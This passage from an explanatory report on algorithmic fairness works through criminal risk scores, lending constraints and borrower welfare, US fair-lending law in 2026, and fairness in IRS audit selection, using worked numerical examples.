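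| Base rate (share with a new arrest) | 30% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10/70 = 14% | 30/50 = 60% |
| False negative rate | 15/30 = 50% | 5/50 = 10% |

The score is perfectly calibrated, yet the error rates differ even more than in Broward County. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that some such difference is unavoidable. They compare average scores instead of labels. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members who have a new arrest, and y the average score of the others. In a calibrated tool, the average score of the whole group equals its base rate:

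p = px + (1 − p)y, and therefore p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x).

In group A, x is 0.40 and y is 0.26. In group B, x is 0.56 and y is 0.44. If both averages were the same in the two groups, the right-hand side would be too, so the base rates would be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1, y is 0 and the fraction is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a tool can come close to meeting all the conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

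When base rates are equal, a score can meet the conditions, for instance by being the same for everyone, but a more informative score may still not meet them.

Chouldechova derives a similar result for labels. If PPV is the share of people labelled higher risk who have a new arrest, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In ProPublica's data, p/(1 − p) is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If PPV and the false negative rate were equal across the groups, the false positive rate would be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS could give Black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants and the same PPV of 59 per cent, but it would then label about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who were later rearrested as low-risk, instead of 28 per cent. Chouldechova suggests that it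 may sometimes be better to let PPV differ, for instance by using a separate cut-off for each group.

### Infra-marginality

A judge who detained everyone with a score of 60 per cent in the example would hold both groups to the same standard. The judge would still detain 60 per cent of the people in group B who would have had no new arrest, compared with 14 per cent in group A. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a judge applies one standard depends on how the judge treats people at the margin, who are only just risky enough to detain. An error rate also counts people further from the margin, so it depends on how risk is spread within each group. Two groups with the same average risk can have different error rates if one has more people at the extremes.

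The idea comes from research on discrimination by people. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) describes two imaginary situations in which police search drivers. For each group, the share of drivers searched and the share of searches that find contraband are the same in both situations. In one, the police search blue drivers when the chance of finding contraband is at least 25 per cent, but red drivers only when it is at least 30 per cent. This disadvantages blue drivers, but the standard tests suggest discrimination against red drivers.

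A false positive rate can also fall because the scores have become less accurate. Using the Broward data, Corbett-Davies and Goel predicted arrests for violent crime and supposed that judges detained anyone with a risk above 25 per cent. They then averaged low and high risks together for Black defendants. The false positive rate for Black defendants fell to that of white defendants only when the scores were barely better than chance at predicting who would be arrested for a violent crime. At that point, the judges were no longer detaining the riskiest defendants.

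More policing can have the same effect. In ProPublica's table, 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest had a higher-risk label. Suppose the police arrested another 1,000 Black people for minor drug offences, and all of them received low scores and were not arrested again. The false positive rate would drop from 45 to 29 per cent, although nobody would be better off.

Infra-marginality explains why a fair threshold can produce unequal error rates, but it doesn't prove that COMPAS was fair. Calibration doesn't prove it either, as the bank's address-based predictions showed. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine that 20 per cent of Black defendants and 20 per cent of white defendants reoffend. A tool gives Black defendants risk scores of 10, 20 or 40 per cent but gives every white defendant 20 per cent. The scores are calibrated, but with a threshold of 30 per cent only Black defendants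 go to jail. Corbett-Davies and colleagues know of no organisation that has done this on purpose. However, they made slightly better predictions than COMPAS with a standard statistical model, so the COMPAS scores missed some of the available information.

### What equal rates cost

To estimate the cost of a fairness constraint, Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that a court wants to prevent violent crime without detaining more people than necessary. Its utility is

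number of violent crimes prevented − c × number of people detained,

where c, between 0 and 1, is the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes. Without a constraint, the best policy is again a single threshold, here a risk of c.

They applied this to 3,377 Broward defendants, using arrest for a violent offence within two years as the outcome. They set the threshold so that the court would detain 30 per cent of defendants, about the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. With a single threshold, the court would detain 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants. Among those not arrested for a violent offence within the two years, it would detain 32 per cent of Black defendants and 14 per cent of white defendants.

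As with the bank's loans, the best way to satisfy demographic parity is to use a separate threshold for each group. The researchers prove the same for equal false positive rates by considering an exchange within one group. Suppose a court detains ten people with a 20 per cent risk of committing a violent crime while releasing others with a 50 per cent risk. Eight of the ten would not commit a violent crime if released. The court can free all ten and instead detain sixteen of the riskier people, eight of whom would not commit one either. The false positive rate stays the same, but the court now prevents eight crimes instead of two. It detains six more people to prevent six more crimes, which is worthwhile whenever c is below 1.

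The next table gives the estimated loss from each constraint when the court still detains 30 per cent of defendants. The last constraint requires equal detention rates only among people with a similar number of prior convictions.

| Constraint | Detainees who would go free under a single threshold | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
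| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates at similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Under demographic parity, 170 of every 1,000 detainees would be people whom the court would otherwise release, and 170 riskier people would be free in their place. These estimates come from one county, and "low risk" means only below the common threshold, so some of the 170 may be just below it. Low-risk people would be detained partly because the total number of detainees is held fixed. If a court raised the threshold for Black defendants and kept the threshold for white defendants the same, it would detain no additional white defendants, but it would still release more people who go on to commit violent crimes.

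Corbett-Davies and Goel add that, as in the diabetes example, both groups may be harmed. If the right threshold for detaining anyone is a 25 per cent risk, demographic parity in Broward would require thresholds of 16 per cent for white defendants and 31 per cent for Black defendants. Low-risk white defendants would go to jail, while Black communities would suffer most of the additional crime, because most violent offenders know their victims.

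That argument assumes that detention does equal harm to every defendant. The same two thresholds would be optimal without any constraint if detaining a Black defendant did as much harm as 0.31 violent crimes and detaining a white defendant did as much as 0.16. Someone might defend this difference by pointing to the effects of mass imprisonment on Black communities, but would then have to justify the numbers. Race-specific thresholds would probably also face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply to government action. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a court can reduce wrongful detention without race-specific thresholds, by collecting better data, raising the threshold for everyone or replacing jail with supervision.

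### Penalising predicted risk

Jørgensen and colleagues use the same records to show how to repair a utility. In their version, the decision D is the predicted risk, a number between 0 and 1, and Y is 1 if the defendant is arrested again within two years and 0 otherwise. The original utility is −(D − Y)². The average of (D − Y)² is called the Brier score, and a lower score means more accurate predictions.

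They choose charge degree, which is either misdemeanour or felony, as the only essential feature, meaning the only legitimate ground for predicting a higher risk. Race still has value of information once charge degree is known, because Black defendants have a higher re-arrest rate than white defendants at the same charge degree. The utility therefore fails the test. To repair it, they add a penalty on the predicted risk of Black defendants:

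−(D − Y)² − λD, if the defendant is Black.

They then choose λ to make the value of race as small as possible. Finally, they train a model to maximise the new utility using age, sex, race, prior offences, charge degree and the COMPAS score. The table gives averages over 20 random splits of the data.

| | Original utility | Repaired utility |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty λ | 0 | 0.27 |
| Mean predicted risk, Black defendants | 0.56 | 0.44 |
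| Mean predicted risk, white defendants | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.215 |

Predicting the same risk for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.250, so the repair removes about a fifth of the model's improvement over a constant prediction.

The effect of the penalty on each prediction follows from a short calculation. If a Black defendant's true risk is r, the expected utility of predicting D is

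−(D − r)² − r(1 − r) − λD.

The derivative with respect to D is −2(D − r) − λ, which is zero when

D = r − λ/2.

The best prediction is therefore the true risk minus half the penalty, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 0.27, the model should subtract 13.5 percentage points from every Black defendant's risk. The reported average falls by slightly less, 12 points, partly because predictions can't go below zero. Subtracting 0.135 also adds 0.135², or 0.018, to the expected squared error of the prediction for each Black defendant. Since about 60 per cent of the defendants are Black, the Brier score should rise by about 0.011, close to the reported rise of 0.010.

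After the repair, the score is no longer a calibrated probability. Among defendants with a predicted risk of 0.30, about 30 per cent of white defendants and about 43.5 per cent of Black defendants will be arrested again. A judge who reads the score as a probability will therefore underestimate the risk for Black defendants, although one who knows about the penalty can add the 13.5 percentage points back.

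If a court instead applies a fixed cut-off to the repaired score, the penalty has the same effect as separate thresholds. With a cut-off of 0.50, the court detains white defendants with a true risk above 50 per cent and Black defendants with a true risk above 63.5 per cent. The repair would then raise the same constitutional problem as the constraints.

Race has no value once charge degree is known if the adjusted predictions for Black and white defendants are equal at each charge degree. Half the penalty must therefore equal the gap in re-arrest rates between Black and white defendants with the same charge degree. If that gap differs between misdemeanours and felonies, a single penalty can only make the predictions approximately equal. Charge degree accounts for little of the overall gap in re-arrest rates, so the repair removes nearly all of the gap in average predictions, which end up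 at 0.44 and 0.43 for the two groups. Average scores are then close to demographic parity, though detention rates could still differ at any particular cut-off.

Adding 13.5 points to every white defendant's risk would close the gap just as well and pass the same test. Jørgensen and colleagues consider only penalties on the predictions for Black defendants, so their choice of formula determines which group's scores change. With a fixed cut-off, lowering Black defendants' scores releases more of them and detains nobody new, whereas raising white defendants' scores would send more of them to jail.

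### If prior offences are essential

Charge degree is an unusually narrow basis for judging risk. Courts routinely consider a defendant's record, and Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines explicitly include it. If prior offences were also treated as essential, the penalty would only need to remove the gap between Black and white defendants with similar records.

Suppose that, whatever their race, 35 per cent of defendants with few prior offences are re-arrested, and 65 per cent of those with many. If 70 per cent of Black defendants and 30 per cent of white defendants have many, the overall re-arrest rates are 56 and 44 per cent. If charge degree were the only essential variable and were unrelated to the other variables, the penalty would be 0.24. If prior offences were essential as well, race would add nothing and the penalty would be zero.

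Jørgensen and colleagues do not test this choice, but other results from Broward suggest that the penalty would shrink. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that Black defendants were more likely to have prior arrests, and that adding race to a model with age, sex, prior convictions and the COMPAS violence score did not improve its ranking of defendants by risk. But that model predicted violent arrests, so the result may not hold for all arrests. ProPublica found that Black defendants had more new arrests than white defendants within each of the low, medium and high categories, so race might still improve predictions even when much else is known about a defendant.

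Prior offences reflect what a defendant has done, which is a reason to include them. But a record lists only the offences the police learned of, so if officers patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, two people who have behaved identically can have different records. Prior offences then resemble the grades that discrimination shifted against one group of college applicants. One could treat past conduct as essential and the record as a flawed measure of it, but correcting the record would require knowing how much the police distort it.

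One could also declare re-arrest itself essential, just as the mathematics department could have chosen graduation. The original utility would then pass without a penalty, so the choice of essential features can lower the penalty from 0.27 to zero on the same data.

### When re-arrest stands in for crime

All these calculations use re-arrest as a stand-in for crime, because nobody observes all crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 showing that the police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. Some defendants with no new arrest must therefore have reoffended without getting caught, and if the chance of getting caught differs by race, comparisons of error rates between races can be misleading.

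Suppose the records show new arrests for 30 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another. Two explanations fit equally well:

- 40 per cent of each group reoffended, and the police caught three quarters of the offenders in one group and half in the other.
- 40 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other reoffended, and the police caught three quarters and two thirds of them.

If the first explanation is right, the whole gap comes from policing, and a penalty of 0.20, which subtracts ten points, would correct it exactly. If the second is right, the gap in crime really is ten points, and the same penalty would erase a true difference. We can't tell from the records which explanation is right, so choosing λ by the value-of-information test does not establish whether the penalty is justified.

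Constraints have the same weakness. Equalizing false positive rates would still mean counting uncaught offenders as people who had committed no new offense. Demographic parity compares groups without using the outcome, but the court would still use predicted arrests to decide whom to detain within each group.

Changing the target variable might help more than either route. Corbett-Davies and colleagues predicted violent offences partly because of evidence that the racial make-up of people arrested for violence matches what victims report. But violent arrests are rarer and harder to predict. Among defendants to whom COMPAS gave a medium or high score for violence, ProPublica found that only 21 per cent of Black and 17 per cent of white defendants were arrested for a violent offence within two years. A court that detained everyone with such a score would mostly detain people who would not have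 been arrested for violence in that time.

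## Loans: equal approval rates, borrowers' welfare and the law

A loan, like detention, affects the person in ways that the decision-maker's utility may leave out. A borrower who repays builds a credit history, while one who defaults may lose savings, a home or the chance of another loan. A fairness constraint that makes a bank lend more to a group can therefore harm that group.

### When a loan hurts the borrower

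Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, give the bank and the borrower separate utilities. The bank in the loan example earns 20 from a borrower who repays and loses 80 on one who defaults, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.80. The borrower's utility is the change in their credit score. In their simulations, Liu and colleagues assume that the score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default. If the borrower repays with probability r, the expected change is

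75r − 150(1 − r) = 225r − 150,

which is zero at r = 2/3. A loan to someone with a repayment probability between 0.67 and 0.80 loses money for the bank but helps the borrower on average. Below 0.67, both lose.

In the loan example, demographic parity helps group B. The bank approves B3, who repays with probability 0.76 and can expect to gain 21 points. It also refuses A4, who would have gained 41.

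Parity can have the opposite effect if group B is poorer. Suppose its five members repay with probabilities of 0.85, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, while group A stays the same. A profit-maximizing bank lends to one member of group B, whose expected gain is 41 points. The table shows what happens if the bank must approve the same share of each group.

| Loans to group B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
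| Total expected change in group B's scores | 41 | 49 | 34 | −4 | −64 |
| Bank's profit if the groups are the same size | 23 | 28 | 18 | −7 | −57 |
| Bank's profit if group A is ten times as large | 185 | 325 | 405 | 425 | 285 |

If the groups are the same size, the bank makes two loans to group B, which is also the best number for that group. If group A is ten times as large, the bank chooses the common approval rate mainly to suit group A, so it makes four loans to group B, and group B's average score falls.

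The first row of figures is a small version of what Liu and colleagues call the outcome curve. The curve rises as long as each additional borrower is likely enough to repay, then falls. They say that a policy causes active harm if the group's average score falls, stagnation if it stays the same, and relative harm if it rises by less than it would have without the constraint. Three loans would cause relative harm, three loans and a 90 per cent chance of a fourth would cause stagnation, and four loans would cause active harm.

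Maximising profit without a constraint can't cause active harm in this model, because the bank's break-even point is higher than the borrower's. Liu and colleagues consider this the normal case, since a bank loses the whole loan in a default but earns only the interest if the borrower repays.

### Equal opportunity can reduce lending

Liu and colleagues also study equal opportunity, the half of equalised odds that concerns people who would repay. Like parity, equal opportunity can push lending to a small, poor group past the point where it helps. It can also reduce lending to the group that already has the lower approval rate, which parity cannot do.

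Suppose two members of group B repay with probability 0.95 and the other three with probability 0.05. Without a constraint, the bank approves only the first two, who make up 40 per cent of group B but 93 per cent of its expected repayers. In group A, the bank approves 84 per cent of expected repayers. The cheapest way to equalise the shares of expected repayers approved is to turn away one of the strong applicants in group B about a fifth of the time. This happens when repayment probabilities vary widely within a disadvantaged group.

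Neither parity nor equal opportunity is always better for the disadvantaged group. Liu and colleagues show that if that group's scores have the same distribution as the other group's but shifted downwards, then under some further conditions equal opportunity is the safer constraint. It raises the disadvantaged group's average score whenever parity does, and for some group sizes only parity causes harm. In other populations, parity is safer.

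Measurement errors strengthen the case for constraints. If the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends them too little even by its own standards, so lending can increase further before it does harm.

### A simulation with American credit scores

Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. The data recorded whether each person had fallen at least 90 days behind on a debt within the following 18 to 24 months. The simulated population was 82 per cent white and 18 per cent Black.

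When a default cost the bank four times what it earned from a repayment, as in the loan example, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity and unconstrained lending changed their scores by about the same amount, and neither caused active harm. When a default cost ten times what the bank earned from a repayment, demographic parity caused no active harm. At that ratio, the bank breaks even only if a borrower has a 91 per cent chance of repaying, so it refuses many people who would benefit from a loan. A constraint that makes it lend more is therefore less likely to expand lending so much that average scores fall.

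The data are real, but the gain of 75 points and the loss of 150 are assumptions, and the results are sensitive to them. If default lowered a borrower's score by only 75 points, the break-even point would be 0.50, and the four loans that harmed the poorer group in the table would instead raise its scores by a total of 97.5 points. The model also leaves out any harm from being refused and covers only one round of lending. A credit score is a rough measure of welfare, since a loan for a car that someone needs to get to work may be worth having even if it lowers their score.

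### Counting the borrower's gain

If a bank knows how loans affect borrowers, it doesn't need approval rates as a substitute for their welfare. Liu and colleagues suggest that it could maximise the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. This makes the borrowers' welfare the objective and the bank's profit the constraint, reversing their usual roles. A bank willing to give up slightly more than 10 in profit would make two loans to the poorer group in the table, however large group A was.

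The multiplier method shows how this differs from demographic parity. Parity adds the same bonus for every member of group B, whether or not the loan is good for them, so with a large enough bonus the bank will lend to anybody. A bank that gives a weight of λ to the borrower's score instead values a loan at

100r − 80 + λ(225r − 150),

and lends when r is above (80 + 150λ)/(100 + 225λ). This threshold falls from 0.80 towards 0.67 as λ grows, but never below it. However much the bank cares about its borrowers, it will not make a loan that it expects to harm them. The weakness is that the bank has to predict the effect of each loan on the borrower, which is harder than counting approvals.

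### Equal approval rates, unequal consequences

Two groups can also receive loans at the same rate but benefit from them unequally. Fadina and Schmidt (2024) illustrate this with mortgages in *When fairness metrics fail*, originally titled *The Unfairness of ε-Fairness*. A policy is ε-fair if the relevant probabilities differ between groups by less than a small amount, ε.

In their example, a borrower puts 90,000 of savings towards a house costing 300,000 and borrows the rest for ten years. During this time the price of the house rises to 400,000. A borrower who defaults has to sell early, for 250,000 on average. Someone who is refused a mortgage keeps the savings but pays 100,000 in rent. Fadina and Schmidt assign these values to the three outcomes:

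| Outcome | Value to the applicant |
|---|---|
| Gets a mortgage and repays | 310,000 |
| Gets a mortgage and defaults | 160,000 |
| Refused | 190,000 |

The bank approves 80 per cent of each group, so demographic parity holds. Of those approved, 95 per cent repay in the standard group and 90 per cent in the protected group. The share of all applicants who get a mortgage and repay is therefore 76 per cent in one group and 72 per cent in the other. The average values are

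- standard group: 0.76 × 310,000 + 0.04 × 160,000 + 0.20 × 190,000 = 280,000;
- protected group: 0.72 × 310,000 + 0.08 × 160,000 + 0.20 × 190,000 = 274,000.

The gap of 6,000 is the four-percentage-point difference in probability multiplied by the 150,000 at stake between repaying and defaulting. Fadina and Schmidt prove that however small the difference in probabilities, some set of utilities makes the gap as large as you like. The proof works by raising the stakes, so it doesn't show that large gaps are common. They also prove a more practical result, that the gap is at most 3εK if no relevant difference in utility exceeds K.

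The mortgage gap is only about 2 per cent of the average value, but the gap in their college example is larger. A college admits 80 per cent of each group, and a degree is worth 170,000. If 90 per cent of the admitted students in one group graduate and 70 per cent in the other, the gap is 27,200. Even if the college admitted everybody in the second group, a gap of 3,400 would remain, so it can't close the gap without helping more of them to graduate.

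Fadina and Schmidt propose to close the mortgage gap by approving 60 per cent of the protected group instead of 80. This is a mistake, because their calculation keeps the share who get a mortgage and repay at 72 per cent, which is impossible if only 60 per cent get one. With 90 per cent of borrowers repaying, a mortgage is worth 295,000 on average, compared with 190,000 for a refusal. Cutting the approval rate to 60 per cent would therefore widen the gap to 27,000. Closing the gap would require raising the rate to about 86 per cent, assuming that the additional borrowers were equally likely to repay.

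Their other suggestion, making default less costly, does work. If help for struggling borrowers raised the value of the default outcome from 160,000 to 235,000, the gap would halve to 3,000 with no change in approval rates.

Mortgages also cast doubt on the assumption that banks are more cautious than their borrowers should be. Fadina and Schmidt point out that the bank can sell the house after a default, so most of the risk falls on the borrower. By their figures, a mortgage is worth having if the borrower's chance of repaying is above 20 per cent. Suppose a lender earns 40,000 from each mortgage that is repaid and loses 5,000 on each default. It breaks even when the chance of repayment is 11 per cent, so it would profit from lending to people with a chance between 11 and 20 per cent, whom the mortgage makes worse off. Liu and colleagues' guarantee that maximising profit does no active harm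 does not hold for such a lender.

### Welfare inside a constraint

A lender can combine the two routes by measuring welfare, as one would in a utility, and then requiring a minimum amount of it. Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues proposed this in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018). Their title refers to John Rawls's idea that we should choose rules for society as if we didn't know what position we would occupy in it. A cautious person in that situation would care about the average benefit but also about the risk of ending up with very little. Heidari and colleagues therefore minimise prediction errors subject to a constraint of the form

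average of bᵢ^α ≥ τ, with 0 < α < 1,

where bᵢ is the benefit that person i gets from the decision and τ is the required level of welfare. The smaller α is, the more the measure favours an equal distribution.

With α = 1/2, two people with benefits of 1 each contribute √1 + √1 = 2. Benefits of 2 and 0 contribute only about 1.4, although the total benefit is the same. Benefits of 4 and 1 contribute 3, more than benefits of 1 each, because one person gains and nobody loses. Reducing someone's benefit to make outcomes more equal never raises the measure. The constraint is convex when benefits depend linearly on predictions, which makes it easy to include in standard training methods. It makes no reference to groups, which avoids some legal problems, but a policy can satisfy the constraint while one group does much worse than another.

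In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) score each policy on the decision-maker's expected utility and on how fairly average welfare is distributed between groups of affected people. The fairness score can reward equality between groups or the welfare of the worst-off group. A policy is on the Pareto frontier if no other policy improves one score without lowering the other. In college admissions, by contrast, Pareto dominance depended on committee members' preferences.

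They prove that every policy on the frontier can take the form of thresholds on the predicted probability of success, which may differ between groups. The frontier depends on the population, the utilities and the fairness score, but not on the type of model. To find it, a lender needs only the distribution of repayment probabilities in each group.

Some of the thresholds are upper limits, so the policy prefers people who are less likely to succeed. The bank's two utilities show how this can happen. Suppose group A starts with much higher credit scores, and a regulator demands equal average scores a year later. If helpful loans to group B are not enough to close the gap, the bank has to lower group A's scores. With a weight of 0.6 on doing so, a loan to a member of group A is worth

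100r − 80 − 0.6(225r − 150) = 10 − 35r

to the bank, which is positive only if r is below 0.29. The bank would refuse everyone in group A who was likely to repay and lend to those most likely to default. A score based on the welfare of the worst-off group would give it no reason to do this.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disproportionately disadvantages a group without a legitimate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) and in housing in 2015.

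The ban on disparate treatment limits both approaches, because separate thresholds and utilities with a term for group membership treat people differently by group. But removing the commission from the bank's utility changes the bank's objective without using anyone's group in a decision.

A lender could use group membership only in training, for example by penalising differences in approval rates while fitting a model that never receives an applicant's race as an input. In substance, this may not be very different from using race in the decisions themselves. Wilms and Heitz give an example in which a model learned separate thresholds for two groups without access to the protected attribute, which is possible when other inputs reveal group membership.

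Whether such training is legal remains unsettled. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that a city could not discard the results of a promotion test because of the race of those who passed, unless it had strong evidence that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact. The Court also said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Training a model resembles designing a test more than discarding its results, but *Ricci* concerned employment and involved no algorithm.

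### The search for less discriminatory models

In a typical disparate-impact case, the plaintiff must first show that a rule disadvantages a group. The defendant must then show that the rule serves a legitimate purpose. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same purpose. Lenders can look for such alternatives in advance by training many models and comparing their profits and approval rates, since models that predict equally well overall can approve different applicants.

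Changing the utility can also produce an alternative. The bank in the original loan example could give the same weight to every borrower's expected change in credit score.

| Weight on borrower's score | Threshold | Approvals in A and B | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 4 and 2 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 4 and 3 | 66 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 4 and 4 | 58 |

With a weight of 1, the approval rates are equal although the bank uses one threshold for everybody. The bank gives up 12 in profit, compared with 9 under demographic parity with separate thresholds. The rates are equal here by chance, because the weight does not guarantee any particular approval rates. The bank would probably argue that an alternative costing 17 per cent of its profit does not serve its purpose. It would find the smaller weight harder to reject, since that costs only 6 per cent and gives group B 50 per cent more loans.

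Wilms and Heitz suggest using their frontier to judge whether a better alternative exists. If a lender's model is far from the frontier, some policy would be both fairer and more profitable. But the frontier includes policies that use group membership explicitly, so a lender could be far from it and still have no lawful way to get closer.

### Lending law in late 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that now include race, sex, age and religion. From 1977, its implementing regulation, Regulation B, allowed for an "effects test", meaning liability for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, removed the test in a final rule that it published on 22 April 2026 and that took effect on 21 July. According to the agency's summary on its page for *12 CFR Part 1002*, it also stated that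 the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) relies mainly on the wording of the Act. Congress prohibited discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, and the agency found none of the language about effects that the Supreme Court had relied on in other statutes. Opponents pointed to a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices, but the agency gave more weight to the text. It also worried that disparate-impact liability might lead lenders to consider protected characteristics to avoid being sued.

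The rule doesn't settle what the Act means. The CFPB acknowledges that the Supreme Court has never decided the question and that courts have the final word. A borrower could therefore still sue and ask a court to reject the agency's reading, although the Act protects lenders who follow official rules in good faith. On 29 October, the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts challenged the rule in federal court (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. No ruling in either case appears to have been reported by early December.

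The same rule restricts special purpose credit programmes, the most direct legal counterpart to a group bonus. Regulation B had allowed lenders to set up these programmes for people who would otherwise be refused credit or offered worse terms, and to require participants to share a characteristic such as race or sex. The CFPB now prohibits lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex in this way. The rule therefore removes both a reason for lenders to reduce disparities in approval rates and an explicit way to do so.

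Disparate impact still applies to lending under other laws. Mortgage lenders can face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on housing still stands. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance stating that federal and state civil rights protections, including those in lending, remain enforceable, according to Smith (2026) in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

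New Jersey's disparate-impact rules took effect in late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike them down. The association argues that the rules push lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This argument is plausible for a lender that can equalise its approval rates only by setting separate thresholds by race, but less convincing for one that could narrow the gap by changing what it values in every applicant, as the bank does when it counts its borrowers' gains.

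## Tax audits: both routes tried on the same records

When researchers tried both fairness constraints and a change of objective on the same American tax returns, changing the objective worked much better. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, 2022) worked with the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, to study how the rule for choosing audits affects people with different incomes. A team that included some of the same researchers then used IRS records to explain why the agency audits Black taxpayers far more often than others.

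### Who misreports and who gets audited

The IRS usually audits returns that look suspicious, so ordinary audits don't show how common misreporting is. Black and colleagues therefore used 71,900 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had picked at random and examined almost line by line. In this sample, the share of people who had understated their tax by more than $200 rose with income, and the average amount understated was largest among the top tenth of earners.

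In practice, the IRS audited the lowest earners in 2014 at a higher rate than any other income group except people earning nearly $1 million. An audit can be especially hard on people with little money, because the IRS often withholds their refund until the audit is over.

Black and colleagues wanted audit rates to rise with income, as misreporting does. This is a simple version of vertical equity, the idea in public finance that people in relevantly different situations should receive appropriately different treatment. They accept that a full analysis would also consider deterrence and the burden of audits on taxpayers.

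The researchers divided taxpayers into ten income groups of equal size and let each rule select 0.644 per cent of all taxpayers, the average audit rate in those years, or about 1.1 million audits a year. Most of the rules used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The classifier version predicts the probability that someone has understated their tax by more than $200, and the regression version predicts the amount understated.

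| Rule for choosing audits | Revenue ($ billion) | Audits finding nothing | Cost to the IRS ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear classifier | 6.07 | 12.8% | 0.21 |
| Random-forest classifier | 3.05 | 3.5% | 0.08 |
| Same, with demographic parity | 2.75 | 8.0% | 0.07 |
| Same, with equal true positive rates | 0.69 | 12.4% | 0.15 |
| Same, with equalised odds | 0.53 | 13.6% | 0.15 |
| Same, with audit rates that may not fall as income rises | 3.00 | 4.0% | 0.10 |
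| Random-forest regression on the amount | 10.22 | 23.3% | 0.50 |

Equalizing true positive rates means auditing the same share of misreporters in every income group. An agency that knew exactly what everyone owed could have recovered $29.4 billion with the same number of audits.

### Why changing the target worked

The linear classifier resembles the models that the IRS has used since the 1970s. The random forest does the same task better, with far fewer audits that find nothing, but it brings in half as much money and selects nobody from the top fifth of earners. Both models treat a $300 error the same as a $300,000 one, and the errors of people on low and middle incomes are easier to predict.

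A small example shows why constraints don't solve this problem. Suppose an agency can do 100 audits, and taxpayers belong to two income groups of equal size. In the low-income group, 100 people each have a 95 per cent chance of owing another $2,000. In the high-income group, 100 people each have a 90 per cent chance of owing another $2,000, and another 100 each have a 50 per cent chance of owing another $40,000. Everyone else has paid in full.

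| Rule | Low-income audits | High-income audits | Expected revenue | Audits finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of an error | 100 | 0 | $190,000 | 5% |
| Same, with equal audit rates | 50 | 50 | $185,000 | 7.5% |
| Highest expected amount | 0 | 100 | $2,000,000 | 50% |

The constraint moves half of the audits to the high-income group, but within that group the agency still picks the people most likely to have made an error and misses those who owe the most. Changing the target changes the ranking both within and between groups. In the real data, the regression produced audit rates that rose almost steadily with income and came close to those of the perfectly informed agency.

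The value-of-information test would not have detected the fault in the classifier's objective. If the essential feature is the amount someone misreported, a utility that counts errors above $200 depends only on that feature, and so does one that adds up the misreported dollars. Both utilities are therefore VoI-fair with respect to income, although they lead to audits of very different people. The classifier's objective was a poor measure of what the agency wanted.

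A partial correction can make the disparity worse. When Black and colleagues raised the minimum amount that counted as an error from $200 to $5,000, the classifier concentrated audits even more on people with lower incomes. The audits shifted to high earners only when the minimum reached $10,000, and they then brought in $10.1 billion, about as much as with the regression.

### Constraints that fail at the cut-off

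There was a good reason to expect equalised odds to help. Suppose a share p of an income group has misreported, and the agency audits a share β of misreporters and a share α of everyone else. The group's audit rate is then

βp + α(1 − p) = α + (β − α)p.

Equalised odds requires the audit rate among honest taxpayers (α) and the audit rate among misreporters (β) to be the same in every group. If auditors audit misreporters more often than honest taxpayers, β is larger than α, and a group's audit rate rises with its misreporting rate, p. Since misreporting rises with income, audit rates would too. Requiring only equal true positive rates would give an audit rate of βp divided by the share of the group's audits that find an error. This also rises with income, unless that share rises faster than misreporting does.

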